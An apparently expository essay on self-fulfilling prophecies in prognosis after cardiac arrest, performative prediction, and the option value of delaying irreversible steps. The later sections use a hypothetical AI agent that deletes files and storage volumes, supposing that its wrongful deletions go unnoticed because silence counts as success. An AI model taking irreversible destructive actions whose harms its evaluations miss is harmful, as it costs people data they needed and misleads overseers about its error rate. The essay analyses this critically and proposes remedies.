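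Part of this improvement comes from watching people recover. By the end of the second week, the typical patient with a good outcome had reached 17 out of 23 on a scale of responsiveness, compared with 4 for those with a poor outcome. Doctors would hardly have considered withdrawing life support from someone who was clearly waking up, so the lower false positive rate at 14 days doesn't mean that the test had become much better at predicting outcomes for patients who were still unresponsive. But the patients who recovered lived long enough to do so only because treatment had continued.

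Requiring two findings also helped. Of the 15 patients with two or more unfavourable findings in the first week, one had a good outcome. That patient had absent reflexes and one of the worst EEG patterns, but had a response to a nerve pulse and an NSE level below the cut-off. None of that patient's unfavourable findings remained by the second week. None of the 16 patients with two or more unfavourable findings at 14 days had a good outcome.

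### How far to trust a rate of zero

A false positive rate of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%. If the worst EEG patterns appeared in 17% of patients who go on to recover, about one in 40 studies of 20 such patients would still find no one with those patterns. By the same calculation, the true recovery rate among patients with two or more findings could be as high as 21%, even though none of the 16 recovered. The Korean and Italian records described earlier are much stronger evidence, since none of their 413 patients with two or more findings recovered well enough to live independently.

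Excluding patients whose treatment doctors withdrew creates a different problem, because those patients may be in worse condition than the ones who remain in the study. Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 such patients, who had resembled the others on arrival but had much worse test results within two weeks. Of these patients, 48% had no response to a nerve pulse, compared with 7% of the included patients who did badly and none of those who did well. Using a statistical model built on the included patients, the researchers estimated at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 excluded patients with complete data.

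Goetze and colleagues argue that they would expect the opposite if doctors had withdrawn treatment from patients who could recover. That argument seems too strong. The treating doctors knew the test results, so the patients whose treatment they withdrew would tend to have bad results even if those results were wrong. If four of the 39 would have recovered despite the worst EEG patterns, the false positive rate at 14 days would be 4 in 24, or 17%, instead of zero. The researchers also did not systematically record later decisions to limit treatment, so doctors acting on bad test results may still have contributed to some of the deaths.

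Because the rule is cautious, it misses many cases. Each pair of tests found under 22% of the patients who went on to have a poor outcome, so most of them would have remained in the indeterminate group. The tests would probably find a larger share on an ordinary ward, because the study excluded many of the worst-affected patients. Goetze and colleagues also used a stricter NSE threshold than the European guideline, 90 micrograms per litre instead of 60. It produced no false positives, but identified only 17% of poor outcomes in the first week and 10% by day 14. Repeating a test therefore doesn't always help, since NSE falls again after its peak.

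### The case against waiting

Where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, more patients survive with severe brain damage. Nolan and colleagues compare two studies from places with different withdrawal practices. In a northern European study, 1 of 243 survivors was in a vegetative state (awake but showing no awareness) six months after cardiac arrest. In an Italian study, where withdrawal was rare, 61 of 195 (31%) were. The patients may have differed in other ways, but the gap is so large that how often doctors withdraw treatment probably explains much of it.

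Long treatment is also hard on patients and families. After some weeks, a patient usually needs a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe for the ventilator, and a feeding tube through the wall of the stomach. Relatives may have to give up work to care for the patient, and families who pay for treatment themselves can be pushed into poverty. The Society's panel also counts the use of hospital resources as a burden. Half of the German patients with recorded stays spent 16 days or more in intensive care. When a unit is full, another patient may have to wait for a bed or go without one.

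Some doctors and relatives also worry that waiting will remove the chance to let the patient die. The brainstem withstands lack of oxygen better than the parts of the brain that support awareness, so a patient may start to breathe unaided without ever waking. Removing the ventilator then no longer causes death, which makes continuing treatment less reversible than it first appears. Nolan and colleagues report that some people call the period before the patient can breathe unaided a "window of opportunity for death", and that the fear of missing it can lead to premature withdrawal.

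The Society's panel, which included a patient representative, judged that most people would consider a mistaken death far worse than a long period of uncertainty. That is probably true, but it is harder to weigh a mistaken death against years of survival with severe brain damage. People disagree about which is worse, and knowing a test's false positive rate doesn't resolve that disagreement.

The rules reserve longer observation for patients whose outlook is unclear and who would have accepted the treatment and its risks. When two or more findings agree at 72 hours, there is little medical reason to wait for another week of tests. Nolan and colleagues also advise doctors to discuss the prognosis separately from the decision to withdraw treatment. A patient's age, other illnesses or known wishes may justify withdrawal even when the neurological prognosis is uncertain or favourable.

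Waiting may also leave some chance to withdraw treatment. According to the Society's guidelines, stopping artificial feeding months later is medically, legally and ethically possible in many countries and American states, though not all. Death then takes longer than after removal of a ventilator, and relatives may find it harder to accept.

### Time-limited trials

Doctors and families can also agree in advance how long to continue treatment. In a time-limited trial, the patient receives full treatment for a set period, and everyone knows which signs of improvement to look for and when they will meet to decide what to do next. The Society recommends something close to this for indeterminate cases. If extended observation fits the patient's goals, it should last for a period that depends on how much treatment the patient would probably have accepted.

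Neither guideline sets a waiting period, but the evidence on when patients wake gives some guidance. In the studies the Society's panel reviewed, 83% to 100% of the patients who eventually woke did so within seven days. Most of those who made a good long-term recovery had woken within two weeks. Observing patients for three months or more makes the final outcome more certain, but places a much greater burden on them and their families. Benghanem and colleagues report that the chance of recovery is much lower if a patient is still unconscious after about 25 days to a month and neither drugs nor another illness explains it.

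Repeated examination makes the trial more informative than waiting alone. Goetze and colleagues used the 23-point Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, which measures responses to sights, sounds and other stimuli. First scores were about the same in patients who later did well and those who did badly, but the best score over fourteen days distinguished the two groups better. A best score of 3 or less identified 46% of poor outcomes, more than twice as many as any pair of tests, but it also wrongly flagged 9% of the patients who recovered. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same patients, so it will probably perform somewhat worse elsewhere. A low best score over two weeks is a reason to reconsider treatment, but it is too weak to justify withdrawal on its own.

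The family also needs to know that if the patient begins to breathe unaided during the trial, stopping treatment may mean stopping artificial feeding. The Society's panel advises doctors to explain whether local law allows this. A family that would not or could not stop feeding may reasonably choose a shorter trial.

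## Can a prediction do harm and still look accurate?

When doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis and the patient dies, the death makes the prognosis look correct whether or not it was. Merton named this general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an invented bank. The Last National Bank is solvent in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to take out their savings, and the bank fails within two days because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The people who believed the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right, which Merton called a "reign of error".

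Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. First, the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else, which rules out the failure of a bank that was already insolvent. Second, at least some of the people involved must think the belief merely reflected the facts when it helped create them. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

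### How a harmful model can pass its tests

Hospitals use statistical models to estimate a patient's chance of some outcome, such as surviving for six months, and often adopt a model because it predicted accurately in a validation study. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that using an accurate model to decide treatment can still harm patients. In their hypothetical example, a hospital offers radiotherapy for end-stage cancer only to the patients whom a model expects to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, and in the example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the hospital stops treating the only patients who benefited.

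This harm can raise the model's score on a standard measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of its sensitivity (here, the share of survivors who had slow tumours) and its specificity (the share of non-survivors who had fast ones).

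Suppose the hospital has 100 patients of each kind.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only slow tumours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Specificity | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 130 (69%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Thirty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.77. The model separates the two groups better because the hospital has widened the difference in their outcomes. If the hospital had instead stopped radiotherapy for slow tumours and kept it for fast ones, it would have spared just as many people the side effects without any extra deaths, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

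van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier policy. They prove that a model can be both, under these assumptions:

- a yes-or-no feature, such as tumour type, divides the patients into two groups, and the mix of groups stays the same;
- before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one;
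- afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.

Since the old policy was the same for everyone and the new one is not, treatment changes for exactly one group. Suppose doctors now treat the group with the better outlook, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival. Then either that group gains the treatment or the other group loses it. Either change widens the gap in survival between the groups or leaves it the same, so the AUC can't fall, however accurate the model was on the old data. The new policy harms patients only if doctors stop a treatment that was helping or start one that hurts.

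A change in the AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on the earlier policy and on who now gets the treatment.

| Before the model | With the model, doctors treat | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors treated everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Doctors treated no one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Doctors treated everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
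| Doctors treated no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The table does not apply directly to intensive care, where doctors were already withdrawing treatment from some patients before anyone built a model. The theorem limits what a good AUC can establish, but it is not an estimate of how often real models do harm.

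Calibration is another common test. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. This test would detect the change in the tumour example, because the model still predicts 40% for fast tumours when only 10% of those patients now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it has not changed the outcomes it predicts. Doctors either treat each group as they did before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference to survival.

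They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That is slightly overstated, since stopping radiotherapy for slow tumours would spare 100 people the side effects without changing the model's calibration. But their main point holds. A model that leads doctors to save lives must lose its calibration, just as a harmful one does.

### Why retraining can make the error permanent

A hospital that notices poor calibration will usually update the model with recent data. In the tumour example, this would lower the predicted survival for fast tumours from 40% to 10%. The model would be calibrated again, but patients with fast tumours would still get no radiotherapy.

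*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they are not given ECMO and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will not find out, because none of them receives it.

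Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a mathematical framework for these loops. Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, whatever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) describes the cases and outcomes that appear once people act on those predictions. The "performative risk" of a model is its average loss, or error score, on the data that its own use produces:

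PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).

A model can then be "best" in two senses:

- It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model's use produces. Retraining would return the same model.
- It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, where each model faces the data that its own use would produce.

The tumour example shows how a hospital can settle on a bad policy. Suppose it gives radiotherapy only to patients with at least a 30% predicted chance of survival. If the first model correctly estimates 40% for fast tumours, doctors treat those patients, 40% survive, and the estimate holds. If a small or unlucky sample produces a first estimate of 25%, doctors withhold treatment and 10% survive. Retraining lowers the estimate to 10%, where it stays. The first estimate determines which of these outcomes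 persists.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. A treatment threshold breaks this condition, because a tiny change in the estimate can switch treatment on or off for a whole group.

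Even when retraining converges, it can settle on the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a simple example. The model is a single number θ, the outcome is always 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θ × outcome. If the first model is θ = 1, the outcome is 0.75, and the best model for that outcome is θ = 0.75. Using the new model moves the outcome to about 0.56, so the next model is 0.56, and so on towards zero. Although each new model is the best fit to the latest outcome, the performative risk (the loss after the outcome responds to the model) rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, the highest value it can take.

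The hospital won't find the problem in its own data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain that anyone can check whether a model is stable using data from its current deployment, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what would happen under models that nobody has used. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one already believes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continually from new data will reach stability no matter how the model affects the data, but a stable model isn't necessarily a good one.

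An optimal model can be harmful too if the loss counts only prediction errors. In the tumour example, the average squared error is 0.24 when doctors treat everyone and 0.165 when they withhold treatment from patients with fast tumours, because deaths are easier to predict when nearly all of those patients die. With a 30% threshold, the policy that loses 30 lives is performatively optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it "steering" when using a model lowers the loss by making the world easier to predict. The framework permits other losses, so a hospital could count deaths instead of errors.

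### Evidence from banks, schools and songs

Merton's own example is weaker than it sounds, because there is little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. According to Biggs, runs did force some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals before the federal government insured deposits. In the 1920s, state deposit insurance roughly halved the suspensions that regulators attributed to runs, although these were a small share of all suspensions. Studies of bank failures in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic where Merton set his story, found that the failed banks' finances already differed from the survivors'. Large depositors knew more about a bank's position, and their confidence kept solvent banks going.

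The evidence from schools is stronger because researchers can create the false belief themselves, by telling teachers at the start of the year that some randomly chosen pupils have unusual potential. Biggs cites a pooled analysis in which 63% of these pupils later scored above the other pupils' median on an IQ test, a modest effect. A statistical study in Michigan found a much larger effect for African American pupils, where moving from the lowest to the highest teacher expectation predicted a rise from a C to a B+. In the same data, teachers' expectations mostly matched pupils' earlier performance, so false expectations can have large effects even if they are uncommon.

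Some false beliefs correct themselves. In an online experiment that Biggs also describes, Salganik and Watts inverted a popularity ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. Downloads shifted towards those songs, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. They could recover because they were still available, whereas an irreversible action rules out that kind of recovery.

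Predictions can also defeat themselves. Merton called these "suicidal prophecies". If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Suppose the road is 80% full when the forecast is zero, and each extra percentage point in the forecast keeps 0.6 points of traffic away. A forecast of 20% then leaves the road 68% full, and a forecast of 80% leaves it 32% full. A forecast of 50% comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the general result to economists writing in 1954: if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will be correct after everyone has heard it.

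In medicine, a prediction is often meant to be self-defeating, prompting treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is about to develop low blood pressure. If doctors respond with fluids and a steroid and the patient's blood pressure stays up, the warning looks like a false alarm. The researchers worry that clinicians will mistake these successes for errors, lose trust in the model and stop using it.

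### An agent that counts silence as success

An AI agent that deletes files can do harm and still look accurate. Suppose an agent deletes 1,000 files that it judges to be unused, and its developers count each deletion as correct if nobody complains within a month. People would have needed 50 of those files over the next year, but they complain about only five in the first month. The developers record an error rate of 0.5%, when the true rate is 5%.

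When the agent keeps a file that nobody needs, developers can easily see from the access log that nobody opened it and that deleting it would have been harmless. They therefore see many cases of excessive caution and very few wrongful deletions. If they train the next version on this record, it will delete more readily.

Deleting files can also cause the disuse that seems to justify deleting them. If a monthly report depended on one of the files, the report stops arriving, and colleagues may assume someone cancelled it and make do without it. By the time anyone reviews the deletion, nobody uses the file or asks for it, even though colleagues would still be reading the report if the file had been kept.

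### How to recover the outcomes nobody saw

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* notes that a prediction can fulfil itself only if people use it, so the natural remedy is to look for cases in which they did not. The Korean and Italian patients described earlier are one group of such cases. Another is patients whose doctors continued treatment despite poor test results. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that researchers followed such patients after they left hospital, still unconscious or unresponsive, and found no unexpected late recoveries. That is reassuring, but nobody chose these patients at random, so they may have differed from those whose treatment doctors withdrew.

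Random selection solves that problem. The agent's developers could pick 100 of the 1,000 files at random as a holdout, leave them in place for a year and count the ones that people open. If people open five, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%. The holdout has to last long enough to catch a file that someone needs once a year, and it has to be large if mistakes are rare. If people need one file in 1,000, a holdout of 100 will probably contain none.

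*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes holdout groups of patients who do not receive the treatment a model recommends. Withholding it is hard to justify if doctors believe the treatment works. When the model recommends withdrawing life support, patients in the holdout group stay on it, with the burdens described earlier.

A hospital can also run a cluster-randomised trial, giving the model to some care teams at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other teams. With 200 tumour patients in each arm, about 70 would survive with the model and 100 without it, so the trial would reveal the harm despite the better AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A trial also measures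 only the effect of the policy as a whole, so it can't identify which individual predictions were wrong.

Blinding helps only if it hides the right information. In the protocol for *Continuous deep sedation versus minimal sedation after cardiac arrest and resuscitation (SED‐CARE)*, a doctor who doesn't know which sedation a patient received must make the prognosis, without recommending for or against withdrawing life support. This keeps beliefs about the sedation from influencing the prognosis, which makes the comparison between the two groups fairer. But the doctor still sees the test results, so this blinding can't show whether the tests are wrong about patients who die after life support is withdrawn. To find that out, researchers have to hide the test results, as described earlier.

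Researchers can avoid counting an unseen outcome as a known one. In *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of model using data from 1,254 comatose patients at two American medical centres, 29% of whom woke. One kind counted every patient who died after doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment as having failed to wake. The other used the time until withdrawal and treated what would have happened afterwards as unknown, which statisticians call censoring. The first kind predicted systematically lower chances of waking for patients whose treatment doctors were likely to withdraw.

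In a hypothetical group of 100 similar patients, doctors withdraw treatment from 40 on the third day, before any have woken, and 15 of the other 60 later wake. If the 40 are counted as patients who would never have woken, the estimated chance of waking is 15%. If they are left out because their outcomes are unknown, the estimate is 15 in 60, or 25%, which assumes that the 40 would have woken as often as the 60. If doctors withdrew treatment from the sickest patients, 25% is too high. Without an assumption about the 40, the data show only that between 15 and 55 of the 100 would have woken if treatment had continued for all of them.

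The censoring model in the 2023 study had an AUC of 0.93 at the centre where researchers built it and 0.83 at the other. Those scores can't show which kind of model is right about the patients who died after withdrawal, because nobody knows which of them would have woken.

For systems that learn from hospital records, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. Researchers can also build models that predict what would happen under a specified treatment, rather than under whatever doctors happen to do. Balcarcel and colleagues favour such models but note that the models need either randomised trial data or a strong assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

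The developers of the file-deleting agent could likewise record the outcome of a deletion as unknown when nobody complains. Their error estimates would then depend on similar files that the agent had kept. If the agent always deletes files with "test" in the name that nobody has opened for six months, the developers will have no similar files to learn from. No statistical adjustment can replace those files, so the developers would have to make the agent keep some.

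## What is it worth to keep an option open?

If an agent keeps files that look unused, its developers can find out how often it is wrong about them. Keeping a file can also lead to a better decision about it, because the agent can still delete it next month, when it may know more. In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out how to value this chance to decide later. A government that clears an ancient forest can't restore it, and may not yet know what the forest would have been worth.

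In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, found a flaw in the usual cost-benefit calculation, which compares the expected value of clearing the forest now with the expected value of never clearing it. Clearing is irreversible, but a government that leaves the forest standing can still clear it later. If the government will learn more in the meantime, this comparison leaves out part of the value of waiting and overstates the case for clearing.

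The argument applies even to a risk-neutral decider, meaning one who cares only about the average result and would pay exactly 5 for an even chance of winning 10. Waiting helps such a person because it allows a better-informed choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short proof. Let A be the later benefit of preserving the land and B the later benefit of developing it, both uncertain today. A government that must settle the later choice now can only pick whichever has the higher average. A government that chooses after learning the truth gets the higher of the two in every case. The second can't do worse on average:

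average of max(A, B) ≥ max(average of A, average of B).

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate this with a wild relative of corn from a remote mountain region of Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, it is perennial, so a successful hybrid could spare farmers the cost of replanting every year. They assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any such benefit and a 90% chance that developing it brings a benefit. On average, development is worth about $3.1 billion in the later period and preservation about $0.8 billion. Even so, the chance to learn before choosing is worth $328 million. The government should develop now only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than this. The example is partly hypothetical, and Fisher and Hanemann admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant.

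### The storage volume

The agent that has to cut a cloud-computing bill faces the same kind of choice. Suppose the company has already paid this month's rent on the storage volume, so deleting it now or at the end of the month saves the same 10 in later rent. There is a 10% chance that someone needs the data, and losing it would cost that person 50. The agent could ask around for the rest of the month, which costs 1 in staff time and, in this simple version, always reveals whether anyone needs the data.

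| | Nobody needs it (90%) | Someone needs it (10%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep it for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete it now | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Ask, then decide | 9 | −1 | 8 |

If the agent considers only the first two rows, it will delete the volume, since 5 is better than 0. But asking first is worth 8.

The general condition for waiting takes only a few lines. Let *b* be the saving from deletion, *L* the loss if someone needed the data, *p* the probability that someone does, and *c* the cost of waiting. Then

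value of deleting now = b − pL

value of asking first = (1 − p)b − c.

Asking first is better than deleting now when

p(L − b) > c.

The term *L − b* is the net damage from deleting a volume that someone needs, here 50 − 10 = 40. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that someone needs the volume gives 4, so the agent should be willing to spend up to 4 on asking. Asking must also be better than keeping the volume for good, which requires (1 − p)b > c. This holds here because 9 > 1.

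If the agent had to choose now or never, it should delete the volume whenever the chance that someone needs it is below 20%. If it can ask first, it should delete immediately only when that chance is below 2.5%. An answer that might be wrong would be worth less.

The agent should not always wait. If asking cost 5 instead of 1, asking would be worth only 4, and the agent should delete the volume now. Delay can also make the benefits worth less because they arrive later. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) describes a project that costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the outcome, and investing only if it is good, is worth 1.5 on average before discounting for the delay. Waiting is therefore better only if a gain next period is worth more than two thirds of the same gain today.

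### Two measures of option value

Economists measure the value of keeping an option open in two ways, which often give different numbers. Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann developed the first, quasi-option value, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined the second in a 1994 book on business investment. Traeger explains the difference in terms of what the decision-maker could get under various assumptions.

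Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decider has already postponed the irreversible step:

quasi-option value = value of postponing with learning − value of postponing without learning.

For the storage volume, postponing the deletion and learning from the enquiries is worth 8. If the enquiries produced no information, the agent would spend 1 and then delete the volume anyway, for an average of 4. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 4 = 4.

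The Dixit-Pindyck option value is how much better off the decider is for being able to postpone. It is the value of the best choice when the decider can postpone and learn, minus the value of the best choice when the decision is now or never. For the volume, the first is the larger of 5 and 8, and the second is the larger of 5 and 0, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 8 − 5 = 3. It is smaller than the quasi-option value because it subtracts the loss from delay, which is 1.

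An agent that compares the value of deleting now with the quasi-option value alone could make the wrong choice. Deleting now is worth 5 and the quasi-option value is 4, so this comparison favours deletion. Traeger shows that it leaves out the "simple option value", the gain from being able to act later instead of never. Here that gain is 4, because the agent could still delete next month even if it learned nothing. The two option values add up to 8, which is more than 5, so the agent should wait. The agent could also use the Dixit-Pindyck value directly. If it is positive, postponing is best, and if it is zero, the ordinary now-or-never comparison gives the right choice.

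Even specialists have confused the two. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were equivalent, but the proof cancels terms that are equal only if postponing would be the best choice even without learning, which isn't true of the storage volume. Mensink and Requate corrected the claim in 2005. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* still uses the name quasi-option value for a formula that gives 3 here, so readers of a published figure should check which quantity it measures.

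Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An agent that can't learn anything would delete the volume now and get 5. Information raises that to 8, so its value in the whole decision is 3. The quasi-option value of 4 is what information is worth only to an agent that has already committed to postponing.

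The value of waiting, 8, already includes everything the agent gains from being able to choose later. Adding either number to it, such as 4 for "flexibility", would count the same gain twice. The OECD quotes a textbook as saying that someone who already knows how to make the best sequence of choices has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world, had a larger effect. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the estimated cost of committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement. An agent may therefore gain more from a better estimate of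 *L* than from a more exact calculation of option value.

### Why bad news is the reason to wait

Ben Bernanke reached the same condition in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), a study of why business investment rises and falls so sharply. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that later news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the storage volume, the cost of delay is 1 and a 10% chance of a mistake of size 40 comes to 4, so the rule favors waiting.

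This condition does not depend on how much the agent gains if deleting the volume turns out to be right. If the agent deletes it now and later learns that nobody needed it, waiting would not have led to a better result. Suppose that deleting an unneeded volume saved 30 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged. Deleting now would then be worth 23 on average instead of 5, but asking first would be worth 26. Asking would still be better by 3, because the larger saving is available either way and asking still avoids deleting a volume that someone needs.

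Bernanke concludes that the expected value of an irreversible project is a poor guide to when to start it. A firm may be right to begin a barely profitable project today and postpone a hugely profitable one, if later news could show that only the second was a serious mistake. This holds even for a firm that enjoys taking risks. In practice, though, a larger benefit often raises the cost of waiting, because the firm goes without that benefit while it waits. In the storage example, the cost of waiting stayed at 1 only because the company had already paid the month's rent.

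The principle applies when the alternative to waiting is taking the irreversible step now. If there were a 50% chance that someone needed the volume, deleting it now would lose 15 on average, so an agent that had to delete it now or never would keep it. Asking first would be worth 4, because the agent might get the good news that it could safely delete the volume.

The value of waiting depends on how much evidence there is, as well as on which way it points. Two investors can agree that a project has a 50% chance of success and still be right to act differently. Bernanke shows that the one whose estimate rests on fewer observations has more reason to wait, because the next observation could change that estimate more.

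Bernanke also uses the idea to explain how one event can halt investment across an economy. When oil exporters form a cartel, firms do not know how long it will last. Energy-saving machines are the better choice if the cartel survives, and ordinary machines if it collapses. Either kind may look more profitable than keeping the money, but a firm that buys one now may regret it, so many firms wait.

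### When waiting gains nothing

The argument for waiting fails if the agent won't learn anything. If everyone who knew what the volume was for has left the company and no records survive, waiting another month leaves the agent with the same choice and reduces the value of deleting from 5 to 4. Bernanke similarly argues that a firm has no reason to delay an investment if its uncertainty won't shrink soon. The risk may still be a reason never to act, but the agent can work that out today. Before it postpones an irreversible action, the agent should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and by when, as doctors and families do when they agree on a time-limited trial of treatment.

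Information is also worthless if it cannot change the choice. Suppose that losing a needed volume would cost only 8, because its owner could easily rebuild the data. Deletion would save 10 even in the bad case, so the agent would delete the volume whatever it heard. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) shows that the same is true of finer details. If a colleague might need the volume for either a tax audit or a yearly report, and the agent would keep it in both cases, finding out which one does not help it decide. The enquiry is useful only if at least one possible answer would lead the agent to delete the volume and another would lead it to keep it.

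Another exception arises when the only way to learn is to act. Fisher and Hanemann assume that people learn about the wild corn through research, whether or not anyone develops the land. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, consider cases such as oil exploration, where a country must drill to find out whether it has oil. They describe work from 1984 by Freeman, and by Miller and Lad, which found that if development is the only source of information, it is best to develop at least a small part now. Attanasi and Montesano assume that people can learn both from research and from developing the land, and that developing more of it improves their chance of learning. They call the extra gain from learning by acting the "testing value".

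Suppose the agent finds 100 volumes left over from the same project. There is a 10% chance that people need all of them and a 90% chance that nobody needs any. No one is left to ask, but if the volumes are needed, deleting one will bring a complaint within a month. The other figures for each volume are the same as before.

| What the agent does | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Delete all 100 now | 500 |
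| Hold all 100 for a month, learn nothing, then delete them | 400 |
| Delete one now, hold the other 99, then decide | 797 |
| Hold all 100 while someone finds out the answer | 800 |

Deleting one volume as a test is much better than deleting all of them or waiting when nobody can answer the question. If somebody can, the test is slightly worse than waiting, because it risks one volume for information the agent could get without any loss. Testing can therefore increase or reduce preservation, depending on what the agent would otherwise have done. Attanasi and Montesano find both effects in their model.

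The example assumes that someone would complain promptly if the agent deleted a volume they needed, but they might not if they used it only once a year. The agent could instead block access to one volume, which would prompt the same complaint without destroying anything and would be worth 800. A reversible test like this is usually better than an irreversible one if it reveals as much.

Withdrawing life support, by contrast, prevents doctors from learning whether the patient would have recovered. This loss doesn't affect the decision about that patient, since nobody could act on that knowledge after the patient died. But it matters for other patients, whose doctors will rely on the same tests to predict recovery. The calculation for one patient leaves out this benefit of continued treatment. Whether doctors should count it is a separate ethical question, because the patient bears the burden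 of the treatment while others gain from the knowledge.

### When better information favours a less flexible choice

Intuitively, the more people will learn later, the more flexible they should stay now. Epstein tested this by comparing decision-makers who face the same uncertainty today but will receive information of different quality before their next choice.

The prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for delaying an all-or-nothing irreversible step. It can raise the value of waiting but not the value of acting now, because later information is useless once someone has taken the step. If it is right to wait for a vague answer, it is also right to wait for a precise one that costs the same and arrives at the same time.

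When people choose how much to do, the result depends on the problem. Epstein's condition uses a function J(x, π), the best average outcome someone can still achieve after choosing an amount *x* today and later holding beliefs *π*. These beliefs are the probabilities they assign to the possible states of the world. The condition concerns the slope of J with respect to *x*, which measures how much a little more *x* today would help, given those later beliefs.

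- If the slope is a convex function of the beliefs (one that curves upwards), better information raises the best choice of *x*, or leaves it unchanged.
- If the slope is concave (it curves downwards), better information lowers the best choice, or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way.

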